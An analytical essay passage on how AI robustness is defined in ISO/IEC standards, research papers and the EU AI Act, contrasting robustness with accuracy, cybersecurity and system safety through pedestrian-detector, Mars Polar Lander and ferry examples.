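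Taken literally, the definition has an unlimited domain and no tolerance, and no useful system could meet it. A detector that is right on 98% of images would have zero accuracy in a place where every image was like the other 2%. In thick enough fog, the image contains no trace of the pedestrian for any program to find. Hardware failure also counts, so cutting the power would be enough to make the system fail. Freiesleben and Grote make the general point with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning method does well on every possible problem. They conclude that universal domains generally "make little sense", because there is always some set of conditions in which a model's performance drops. The detector that never reports anyone does keep the same recall under any circumstances, but only because its recall is always zero.

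It is fairer to read "any circumstances" as a general aim that users of the standard must make specific. The workflow in the ISO/IEC report starts with setting robustness goals and the metrics for judging them, before any tests are planned or run. A draft for a later part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), repeats the phrase and adds that several related properties underlie this general goal. The draft would require an organisation to document the system's intended domain and the unusual conditions under assessment, and to set a threshold before the assessment starts. These requirements nearly match Freiesleben and Grote's four parts.

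The draft also separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is an unusual condition inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. The developers can test the recogniser on Austrian German to tell users what to expect, without promising that it will handle it. A manufacturer could still declare that a pedestrian detector is intended only for clear weather and test it only in those conditions, but the restriction would be documented, so a buyer in a foggy area could see it.

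Another ISO/IEC document has a milder wording, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted for its voluntary guidance on AI risk. As NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes it, a robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". This may be too easy to meet, since sunshine and light cloud already count as a variety. NIST also includes harm in its account of robustness, which the two formulas above do not. It asks that a system in an unexpected setting perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people. A car that pulls over when its detector fails in fog would do well on this requirement, even though the detector's recall has collapsed.

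### A steady classifier and a better one

Suppose classifier A is right 98% of the time in clear air and 90% in fog, while classifier B is right 80% of the time in clear air and 78% in fog. A loses eight points in fog and B loses two, so with a tolerance of five points, only B is robust to fog. Comparing ratios gives the same ranking, since B keeps 97.5% of its accuracy and A keeps about 92%. Yet A is more accurate in both conditions. In 1,000 foggy images, it makes 100 mistakes and B makes 220.

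An organisation would reach these verdicts if it used the draft ISO/IEC standard's method based on performance drops and set the threshold at five points. The draft treats performance as a separate property on which robustness builds, so nobody following it would have to buy B. But a customer who saw only the robustness verdicts would pick the worse classifier.

If the buyer instead sets minimum levels of 95% in clear air and 85% in fog, A meets both and B meets neither. The two-part definition also requires a minimum in clear air, so it excludes B, however steady its performance is. It requires a minimum in fog only if fog counts as a normal condition.

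The drop is still worth measuring. A's loss of eight points suggests that it relies on some feature that fog weakens, and snow or a dirty lens might weaken that feature further. An engineer would want to know this even if 90% were good enough. B's steadiness could also help someone plan a second sensor around a known error rate. But a report that gives only the drop leaves out the accuracy itself, which most buyers would ask about first.

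Defenders of the stability view have an answer to B, though they put it outside the formula. Freiesleben and Grote say that good performance on new data from the training conditions is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. If a model lacks it, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". Tamponi and colleagues likewise assume a fully trained and tested system with an established baseline. But Freiesleben and Grote's definition omits this condition, so a consistently mediocre classifier counts as robust under it. They seem to mean that asking about robustness is pointless until a model is good enough, which is sensible but leaves others to decide what counts as good enough. Tibo and colleagues are more consistent here, but they have to call a useless classifier perfectly robust.

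The TAILOR handbook entry *Robustness* treats failures in normal operation as a matter of reliability, so B's 20% error rate on clear days doesn't count against its robustness, as it would under the two-part definition. A is still more robust than B, because the entry uses Leslie's definition, which concerns how well a system works under harsh conditions. A scores 90% in fog and B scores 78%, and the size of the drop from clear days is irrelevant. A definition of robustness can therefore exclude normal performance without favoring steady but poor systems, a preference that comes from measuring the drop.

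ISO/IEC documents are inconsistent about how reliability relates to robustness. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) found that the ISO/IEC quality model for AI systems makes robustness one part of reliability, while two other ISO/IEC documents make reliability one part of robustness. They conclude that researchers do not yet fully understand the relationship. Under either classification, a contract for a "robust" detector should state its accuracy in clear air, its accuracy in fog and the acceptable loss between them, which makes the choice of classification much less important.

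### A limit on being robust everywhere

The expert group also made robustness a component of trustworthy AI. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) asks how much robustness a trustworthy model could have and proves that one natural requirement is impossible to meet in any interesting case.

The simpler of two theorems rests on three assumptions. First, any realistic input can be gradually changed into any other, passing only through realistic inputs. Second, two inputs count as similar when they are less than a fixed distance ε apart. Third, a behaviour is trustworthy only if it is robust, meaning that if the model shows it on one input, the model also shows it on all similar inputs. Together, these assumptions imply that a trustworthy behaviour occurs on every input or on none.

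Suppose the behaviour is reporting a pedestrian. The proof uses a path of realistic pictures, beginning with one in which the detector reports a pedestrian. Fog thickens until it hides the person, then clears to show an empty road. If the path is 5 units long and ε is 0.1, 51 equal steps cover it, each shorter than 0.1. Neighbouring pictures are therefore similar, so a robust detector that reports a pedestrian in one must also report one in the next. It must then report a pedestrian in the last picture, where the road is empty. A good detector has to change its answer somewhere along the path, so it gives different answers to two similar pictures.

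One might reject the first assumption, since some tasks have gaps between their realistic inputs. Hornischer's main theorem does without it, and without any particular measure of distance. It uses four principles, along with some basic rules of logic:

1. If a model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows it on that input.
2. Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
3. If a model fails to show a trustworthy behaviour somewhere, there is some input on which it robustly fails to show it.
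4. If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that no small change can trick the model into it.

A picture is borderline if the detector reports nobody in it but would report somebody in a similar picture. Suppose that reporting pedestrians is trustworthy. By the fourth principle, never meeting a borderline picture is then trustworthy too. If there were even one borderline picture, the third principle would require a robustly borderline picture, meaning all similar pictures are borderline too. The detector would report nobody in any of them. But by the first principle, the robustly borderline picture is itself borderline, so the detector must report somebody in at least one of them. This is a contradiction, so there can be no borderline pictures. Hornischer adapted the argument from Fitch's lemma, a result in the theory of knowledge that if people could know every truth, they would already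 know every truth.

The third principle is the easiest to doubt, because in the proof it requires a whole neighbourhood of borderline pictures, and there is little reason to expect one. It seems harmless in the case of reporting pedestrians, where a completely black image is a safe case of not reporting one. Rejecting the principle still does not make a fixed ε defensible. Hornischer shows that all four principles hold when similarity means a fixed distance and trustworthy simply means robust, so the conclusion holds in that setting.

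The result still allows several weaker kinds of robustness. If a task's inputs fall into clusters separated by gaps wider than ε, a model can give a different answer for each cluster and still be robust. Another option is to let the safe distance shrink for pictures near the point where the answer changes, but Hornischer considers this too weak. Typical neural networks respond continuously to their inputs, so a classifier that answers "yes" when its score exceeds 0.9 would count as robust in its "yes" answers however badly its developers had trained it. A third option is to require only that a behaviour persist with high probability, such as 70%, under sampling that favours similar inputs. This allows useful classifiers without counting every classifier as robust. Hornischer calls it a promising start but leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

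The theorems also apply only to a guarantee that holds at every input. An engineer can still prove that a detector's answer is stable around each of 10,000 chosen test pictures, or show that its accuracy falls by no more than two points between clear air and a stated kind of fog. The theorems don't rule out a detector with a third answer, "unsure", that always comes between "pedestrian" and "empty road". Some similar pictures would still get different answers, but if the band of unsure pictures were wide enough, no change smaller than ε could switch the answer directly from "pedestrian" to "empty road", and the car could slow down when the answer was "unsure".

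## How the EU AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity

The EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, uses the word "robustness" more narrowly than ALTAI does. ALTAI's second requirement covers accidents and attacks together. In Article 15 of the Act, robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resistance to attack comes under cybersecurity.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain uses in education and law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside check under EU product law. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. But a city could also mount the pedestrian detector at a crossing to keep the traffic lights red while anyone is still on the road. Annex III covers safety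 components used in managing road traffic, so the crossing system would probably be high-risk.

### Three duties in one article

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must also perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle, which is close to what engineers call reliability. Providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market, must ensure that it meets these requirements.

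Accuracy means more here than the share of correct outputs. The Commission's request for technical standards describes it as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*. They found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that settles what level is appropriate. Providers therefore have to choose the metrics, weigh them against each other, decide how to measure them and set a threshold. At the crossing, failing to detect a person is much worse than stopping traffic when nobody is there, so the choice of metric is partly a decision about who bears the risk.

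Paragraph 4 covers robustness and requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. A dirty lens is a fault in the crossing system. Fog is harder to classify because it is neither an error nor a fault, and "inconsistency" does not usually describe weather. The recital explaining this paragraph, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, adds "unexpected situations" to the list, so fog is probably covered. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. For example, the crossing could keep cars on red for a fixed time whenever the camera fails.

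Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning while in use, whose biased outputs may influence their later inputs. Suppose the crossing system saves pictures for retraining only when it detects somebody, and that it detects 90% of people on foot but 60% of wheelchair users. If 950 people cross on foot and 50 in wheelchairs, it saves pictures of 855 people on foot and 30 wheelchair users. Wheelchair users make up 5% of the people crossing but only 3.4% of the new training data, and a detector retrained on those data may miss even more of them. Many researchers would call this a fairness problem, but it is also a robustness problem under the Act.

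Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components that developers use in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Paragraph 5 applies if someone sticks a printed pattern on the road to make a pedestrian detector miss the people walking over it, whereas paragraph 4 applies if a shop's advertisement happens to have the same effect.

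Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. Under Article 13, they must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A buyer could then see, as under the draft ISO/IEC standard, whether the provider had tested a detector only in clear weather.

### Safety as the aim of the law

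Article 1 of the Act, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights as one of the law's purposes. Safety is not one of the three duties in Article 15, but Recital 66, as reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recital AI Act 66* page, connects them. It describes the requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, as necessary to mitigate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

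The Act also addresses safety through risk management. *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, evaluate them and adopt measures against them. Providers must consider both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of the crossing system would have to consider what happens when the detector misses someone, and might add a minimum red time that does not depend on the camera, which would make the crossing safer without making the detector more robust.

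The Act therefore treats robustness mainly as a way to protect people, as Leslie's guide does, but safety is only one of the interests that robustness protects. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Annex III, although its errors are unlikely to injure anybody. Its provider must still make it robust, because an unstable ranking could violate an applicant's right to equal treatment. This counts against defining robustness as part of safety, at least in EU law.

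Risk management under Article 9 also covers some cases that fit poorly under Article 15. Suppose a city engineer, under pressure to reduce queues, makes the detector less sensitive so that the lights turn green sooner. The engineer is authorised to change the settings, so the change is hard to call an attack by an unauthorised third party, and because it is deliberate, it is hardly an error or a fault. But it is foreseeable misuse, so the provider has to consider it and might lock the setting.

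### From the 2019 guidelines to the final Act

The expert group put resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety" in its 2019 guidelines. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces how the wording changed from those guidelines to the Act.

The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed a requirement called "robustness and accuracy". The heading no longer mentioned safety, but robustness still included resistance to attacks. Systems would have to cope with errors and inconsistencies, and withstand both open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms.

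Cybersecurity became a separate term in the Commission's draft law of April 2021. Article 15 of that draft already contained the three duties of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it covered errors and attacks in different paragraphs. But a recital still called technical robustness a key requirement and explained it as resilience both to the system's own limitations and to malicious actions.

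The final Act separates robustness from cybersecurity more clearly than the draft did. Recital 75 still describes technical robustness as a key requirement, but no longer mentions malicious actions. Recital 76, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses the term cybersecurity for protection against attacks by malicious third parties. Where the draft required systems to be "resilient" to errors, the final Act requires them to be "as resilient as possible" and adds that providers must take technical and organisational measures.

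Recital 27 is the exception to this separation, because it keeps the expert group's joint requirement. In it, the legislators recalled the seven principles of the 2019 guidelines, including technical robustness and safety. They explained that this principle covers robustness in case of problems, resilience against attempts to alter a system so that third parties can use it unlawfully, and minimising unintended harm (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). Nolte and colleagues regard the recital as a remnant of the earlier approach.

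Recital 27's wording has limited legal effect. A recital can help a court interpret an unclear article but cannot override a clear one, and Recital 27 describes the principles as non-binding. A provider could not use it to argue that a good result in fog makes up for weak protection against printed patterns. But quoting the recital as the Act's definition of robustness gives the word a wider meaning than it has in Article 15.

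### The case for separating accidents from attacks

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the best argument for a division by intent, although they write about safety and security in general, not Article 15. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. They put robustness to distribution shift under safety and robustness to adversarial examples under security, which is roughly where Article 15 divides them.

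They illustrate the difference with a message m that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may change the message by accident, so Alice also sends a checksum, a short number S = CRC(m) that anyone can calculate from the message. If Bob receives m′ and CRC(m′) does not equal S, he knows something has gone wrong. This works well against noise, but an attacker, Eve, can defeat it by replacing the message with her own and sending its checksum. Alice therefore needs a code that depends on both the message and a secret key k, S = MAC(m, k). Eve does not know the key, so she cannot produce a valid code for her message.

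The checksum fails against Eve because its designers assumed that errors occur independently of the check. That assumption can also fail at the crossing. Suppose one poster in a million would by chance make the detector miss people, and 1,000 new posters go up near the city's crossings each year. The city should expect such a poster by accident about once in 1,000 years, and might reasonably spend its money on the problem of fog instead. But an attacker who can calculate the pattern needs to print only one poster, so the pattern's rarity offers no protection. Random testing would probably not reveal the danger, because a sample of 10,000 posters has only about a 1% chance of containing a harmful one.

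The methods and the staff differ for the same reason. For accidents, an engineer estimates how often each condition occurs and tests the system under those that are common or dangerous. The remedies Lin and colleagues list include confidence thresholds and limits on where a system may operate. For attacks, they ask what is worth attacking, who might attack it and which weakness an attacker could use, and they recommend checking inputs and training the model on adversarial examples. The provider of the crossing system might need both a traffic engineer who knows how slowly some people cross and a security specialist who follows reports of new attacks.

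This is a convincing reason to test for accidents and attacks separately. It is a weaker reason for separate legal duties, because ALTAI has separate questions on accidents and attacks under one heading. But with separate duties, a provider has to meet both, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other.

Lin and colleagues accept that the two fields depend on each other. Their examples include emergency shutdown mechanisms, which exist for safety but need protection from tampering. They also call it a safety failure when an attacker takes over a vehicle and causes a crash. That fits badly with their definition of safety, because the attacker may have intended the harm. The Act avoids this problem by making safety an aim of all three duties, so an injury at the crossing counts as harm to safety whether fog or a poster caused it.

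Their attackers also include malicious insiders, whom Article 15 covers less clearly. A disgruntled employee of the provider who poisons the training data may be neither unauthorised nor a third party. The reference to data poisoning suggests that the legislators also wanted protection from insiders, but the paragraph would have been simpler if they had not specified who the attacker is.

### Difficulties in applying Article 15

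Nolte and colleagues conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience to performance disruptions. In machine learning terms, paragraph 4 largely corresponds to non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. They also found several places where the Act's text is unclear, and they wrote their analysis partly to help the people who draft standards, Commission guidelines and measurement methods.

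The AI Act does not define cybersecurity. Another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, defines it broadly as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect those systems. A power surge that shuts down the crossing's computer would count as a cyber threat, even though nobody attacked it. If this definition applied to Article 15, much of robustness would fall under cybersecurity, and it would make little sense to have separate paragraphs on robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 supports a narrower reading, since it refers to attempts by third parties. Providers will still encounter both meanings, because under Article 42 a certificate from a Cybersecurity Act scheme can create a presumption that a system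 meets the cybersecurity duty in Article 15.

Paragraph 5 is also inconsistent about attacks that don't affect performance. Its opening sentence covers attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but its list of measures includes those against confidentiality attacks. For example, someone could work out from the crossing detector's behaviour that a particular person's picture was in the training data, without altering anything. Recital 76 mentions this attack, called membership inference, and extends the description to attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". With that addition the paragraph is consistent, but it covers more than adversarial robustness.

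The required level of robustness is also unclear. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Suppose a thermal camera costing €20,000 per crossing would raise recall in fog from 90% to 91%. A provider could argue that 90% is appropriate, particularly if cars approach slowly. But the camera would make the system more resilient, so on a literal reading of paragraph 4 the provider would have to buy it, and then whatever device raised recall to 92%. One could also read paragraph 4 as lenient, because it excuses any failure that nobody could have prevented.

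A workable reading comes from Article 8, under which providers must meet the requirements in view of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. "Possible" would then mean possible with established methods, at a cost proportionate to the risk. For a crossing outside a school, the camera might be necessary. This reading brings paragraph 4 close to paragraph 1, so the words "as possible" add little, but the literal reading would put no limit on the duty.

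Paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only "technical solutions", an omission that Nolte and colleagues point out. On a strict reading, a provider could meet the cybersecurity duty without deciding who may change the model or who responds when a customer reports an attack. The omission is probably an oversight, since paragraph 5 also calls on providers to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, and software alone cannot do all of that.

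The duties apply to whole systems, while most robustness research tests models. A researcher might report how often the pedestrian detector misses people after small changes to an image, but the city needs to know how often the lights turn green while somebody is on the road. That also depends on the camera, the software that combines successive images and the minimum red time. The model could do well in tests even if a cheap laser pointed at the lens would blind the system. Article 15 gives no method for working out how robust a system is from test results for its model.

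Providers may not even have enough information to try, because they often buy their models from other companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act and addresses part of this problem. Suppliers of models and other components, except for some free and open-source suppliers, must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This could let the maker of the crossing system run its own attacks on a detector it has bought.

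Separating cybersecurity from robustness also lets providers meet the cybersecurity duty through another law. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as connected cameras. Under *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (Springlex, 2024), a product that meets these requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but not the parts on accuracy and robustness. The Digital Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act. The rule saves providers from proving cybersecurity compliance twice, and it would have been hard to write if the AI Act had a single duty of robustness.

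A general security check may miss attacks specific to AI. An assessor might confirm that the crossing's camera has encrypted connections and regular updates without showing it a printed pattern. *Recital 77*, as published by the European Commission, addresses this by stating that the security assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A recital cannot create a duty, so how well this works will depend on the assessors.

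### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into products such as chatbots. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not require robustness, a difference that Nolte and colleagues examine.

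One reason may be that robustness is hard to specify without a purpose. The crossing detector has a task, so its provider can say what would count as a loss of performance. A model that writes poems, answers legal questions and edits software has no single task. Such a model can still fail without an attacker. For example, it might refuse dangerous requests in English but comply when a confused user makes them in a less common language. Its provider would have to address this failure if it amounted to a systemic risk, but not under a general robustness requirement.

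Article 15 treats a high-risk system's resistance to adversarial inputs as part of cybersecurity. Article 55 instead places adversarial testing of general-purpose models under the duty to evaluate the model, and lists cybersecurity separately. Under the recital on these models, providers should also consider accidental leaks of the model when they plan its cybersecurity, so the distinction between robustness and cybersecurity there does not depend on intent.

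If a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, Article 15 applies to the finished system. The company has to show robustness for its own use, although Article 55 imposed no such duty on the model's supplier.

### When the duties apply

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to comply with Article 15. The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Because standards and national authorities were late, the European Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The current dates are:

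| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as the crossing system | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the EU product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that lawfully sells even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities, such as a crossing system made for a city, must comply by 2 August 2030.

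This exemption could discourage providers from improving their systems. Suppose the provider learns in 2028 of a poster that defeats the detector, and retraining the model would fix the problem. If the retraining counts as a significant design change, the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements at once, but it has until 2030 if it leaves the weakness alone. The amending regulation leaves open whether such retraining would count.

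For products in Section A, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including those of Article 15, where the product's own law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify when this applies. Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, which covers products that mostly follow their own sector's rules. The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

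Cars were already in Section B. The amending regulation states that sector laws will "in due course" include requirements for cars' AI systems corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, but it sets no date. The company could therefore have to show a city that its detector is accurate, robust and secure years before equivalent rules require it to show a carmaker the same.

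## Safety as a property of the whole system

The crossing system could meet all three duties in Article 15 and still contribute to an accident. Suppose a city installs it 80 metres beyond a railway line. At the end of a factory shift, people cross in a steady stream, the detector finds everyone, and the lights stay red for cars. If each waiting car takes up 7 metres, the twelfth car in the queue stops on the rails. The danger comes from combining a good detector, a sensible rule for the lights and a nearby railway, without any fault, fog or attacker.

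System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how the parts of a system interact. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, including the people who run it, so testing one part can't establish that the system is safe.

### Safety and reliability

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues for this position in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A component fails when it does not meet its requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as any unplanned and unacceptable loss, including the loss of a life, a spacecraft or money.

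She concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The reasoning is easier to follow in symbols. Let R₁ to Rₙ be the requirements of a system's components, E the facts about its surroundings, and C a safety constraint, such as "no car stops on the rails". Tests of the components can show that each R holds. Safety also requires that

R₁, R₂, … Rₙ and E together imply C.

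Reliable components are not sufficient for safety. At a pedestrian crossing 80 metres from a railway, the lights can work as specified and still cause cars to queue onto the rails. Nor are reliable components necessary to meet a particular safety constraint. If the lights break and stay green for cars, no queue reaches the rails, although pedestrians can no longer cross safely. Most systems have several safety constraints, and these can conflict. In one of Leveson's examples, train doors must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

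If engineers write C into the requirements for a whole system, a reliable system will be safe by definition, provided that somebody has thought of every constraint. Leveson's example of an unsafe but reliable system is a chemical plant that steadily makes its product while releasing toxins, but the plant counts as reliable only if its requirements omit "release no toxins". Adding constraints to the requirements doesn't help much with components, because the detector's maker has no reason to write a requirement about a railway that only the city knows about.

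*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the argument to AI. It responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Their definition of a system, like the Singapore Consensus's, covered models and the components around them. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the users, the operators and their working instructions. The output "road clear", for example, does no harm until somebody or something acts on it. An engineer can study a model's reliability in isolation but, in Dobbe's view, can say nothing about its safety without knowing where it will be used.

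Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. This follows from the argument if it means that a general-purpose model has no safety apart from its use, but the argument does not show that every system containing such a model is unsafe. Dobbe's practical advice is milder. It is that people building safety-critical systems should often prefer simpler models, which engineers can analyse.

The view Dobbe criticises is common. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, machine learning researchers often equate safety with robustness to changes in the input. The workshop's participants nevertheless agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance, even though it is equally robust in both places.

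### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for an accident in which every component meets its requirements. Her main example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. In her account, the landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software took the signals to mean the spacecraft had landed, as its engineers believed it should, and shut down the engines too early. She holds that both the legs and the software performed correctly.

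The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) largely supports her account. The board reconstructed the probable sequence:

1. About 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute, its three legs unfolded. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the unfolding usually set off a brief false signal.
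2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signals had ended by then, so every sensor passed.
4. The software began to act on recorded touchdowns. Nothing had cleared the false record, so it shut down the engines.
5. The lander, already falling at 13 metres per second, hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

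A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two positive readings, and one under 10 milliseconds never does. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or more. The real lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not exclude other causes, but it had "little doubt" about this one.

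The board disagreed with Leveson on one point. It found that the software was "not properly implemented" and did not behave as its designers intended, whereas she says that it performed correctly. The requirements for the whole spacecraft barred the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later changed to 40. JPL found that the team copied the other touchdown requirements into the software's own specification but left this one out. The program therefore met its specification but broke a requirement of the system, which explains the disagreement.

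Leveson's account needs a small correction, because the system's designers had anticipated the danger. They wrote the 12-metre rule partly to guard against brief false signals, though the rule didn't mention them, and it never reached the programmers. This strengthens the case for looking at the whole system, since the organisation already had the knowledge it needed. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without considering them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. A 1998 test of the legs with the flight software running might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly, and technicians did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

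### Which arguments carry over to robustness

Leveson's argument is about reliability, which concerns specified conditions, while robustness concerns changed ones. Mars Polar Lander shows why the argument cannot simply be restated with "robustness" in place of "reliability". If robustness means stability under stated changes, the software could be described as not robust to a false 25-millisecond signal. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the time at which the engines stop, the modifier is the sensor signal, and the target moved by far more than any sensible tolerance. On that reading, the lander was lost because a component lacked robustness, so it is not an example of a robust component in an unsafe system.

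The engineers had tested the software's robustness. They simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software marked it as bad, ignored it and waited for the other legs. JPL said this gave them some confidence. The software was robust to a sensor that stayed on, but not to one that came on briefly. The accident therefore supports a more limited claim, that a system can pass tests on the changes somebody thought of and still be unsafe.

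Other arguments apply to robustness more directly because they do not depend on an overlooked change. The chemical plant could keep producing through storms and power cuts while leaking toxins. Leveson also describes a pressure tank that engineers strengthen. It then bursts less often, but at a higher pressure and with more damage. If it bursts half as often but does three times the damage each time, the total damage rises by half, so greater resistance to pressure has made the tank more dangerous.

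Something similar could happen in the car. Suppose its engineers improve the pedestrian detector in fog by having it combine several camera images before it reports anyone. Each detection now takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 5.6 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds. If the detector's specification sets a minimum recall in fog but no time limit, and the braking software relies on prompt reports, both components meet their requirements and the car hits people it would previously have avoided. The detector is now more robust to fog, but the car is less safe on clear days because the old version would have detected the same people sooner.

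Dobbe uses facial recognition to show that robustness is not enough for safety, because a reliable system can help a malicious operator marginalise a group of people. Better performance then increases the harm. For example, making the system work equally well in poor light would help the operator find people at night. The example depends on somebody wanting to do harm, so it is better evidence that robustness and safety are different than it is evidence about accidents.

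The argument that reliability is not necessary for safety applies almost unchanged to robustness. Dobbe points out that aviation uses imperfect weather models safely, because crews can update a forecast with real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. A model that does badly in unusual weather lacks robustness as well as reliability, and the same protections apply. A fallback plan can likewise keep a car safe when its detector fails. But in each case, some other part of the system has to work in the conditions where the model fails. Pilots would be much less safe if storms also disabled their instruments.

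The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows that whether a component failure causes an accident can depend on the rest of the system. The ferry capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, which would ordinarily count as a component failure. Leveson reports that a few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. Investigators thought that people on the *Herald*'s car deck would probably have had time to notice and close the doors if the ship had been slower and the water deeper. The car deck also had no dividers to stop water from moving to one side.

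### Steady pursuit of the wrong objective

Safety also fails when a system works steadily towards a goal that its designers should not have set, or did not mean to set. CSET divides the problems of AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand the system. This is narrower than the term's usual meaning, which is giving others justified confidence through evidence. Specification means that the system's behaviour matches what its designer intended.

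Suppose a city trains the software that controls its crossings to minimise the number of people waiting at the kerb. The software might learn to keep the pedestrian light red until people give up and cross further along the road, where there are no lights. It could do this in rain, in fog and with a dirty camera lens. Training it on more foggy images would not help, because the fault is in the objective.

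CSET's division helps in finding the right remedy, but its definition of robustness blurs the categories. A system that stays within *safe limits* in unfamiliar settings is already safe there, whatever its objective. The crossing software would then count as lacking robustness because it drives people into traffic. Robustness must be defined by stable performance, without reference to harm, to keep the categories separate.

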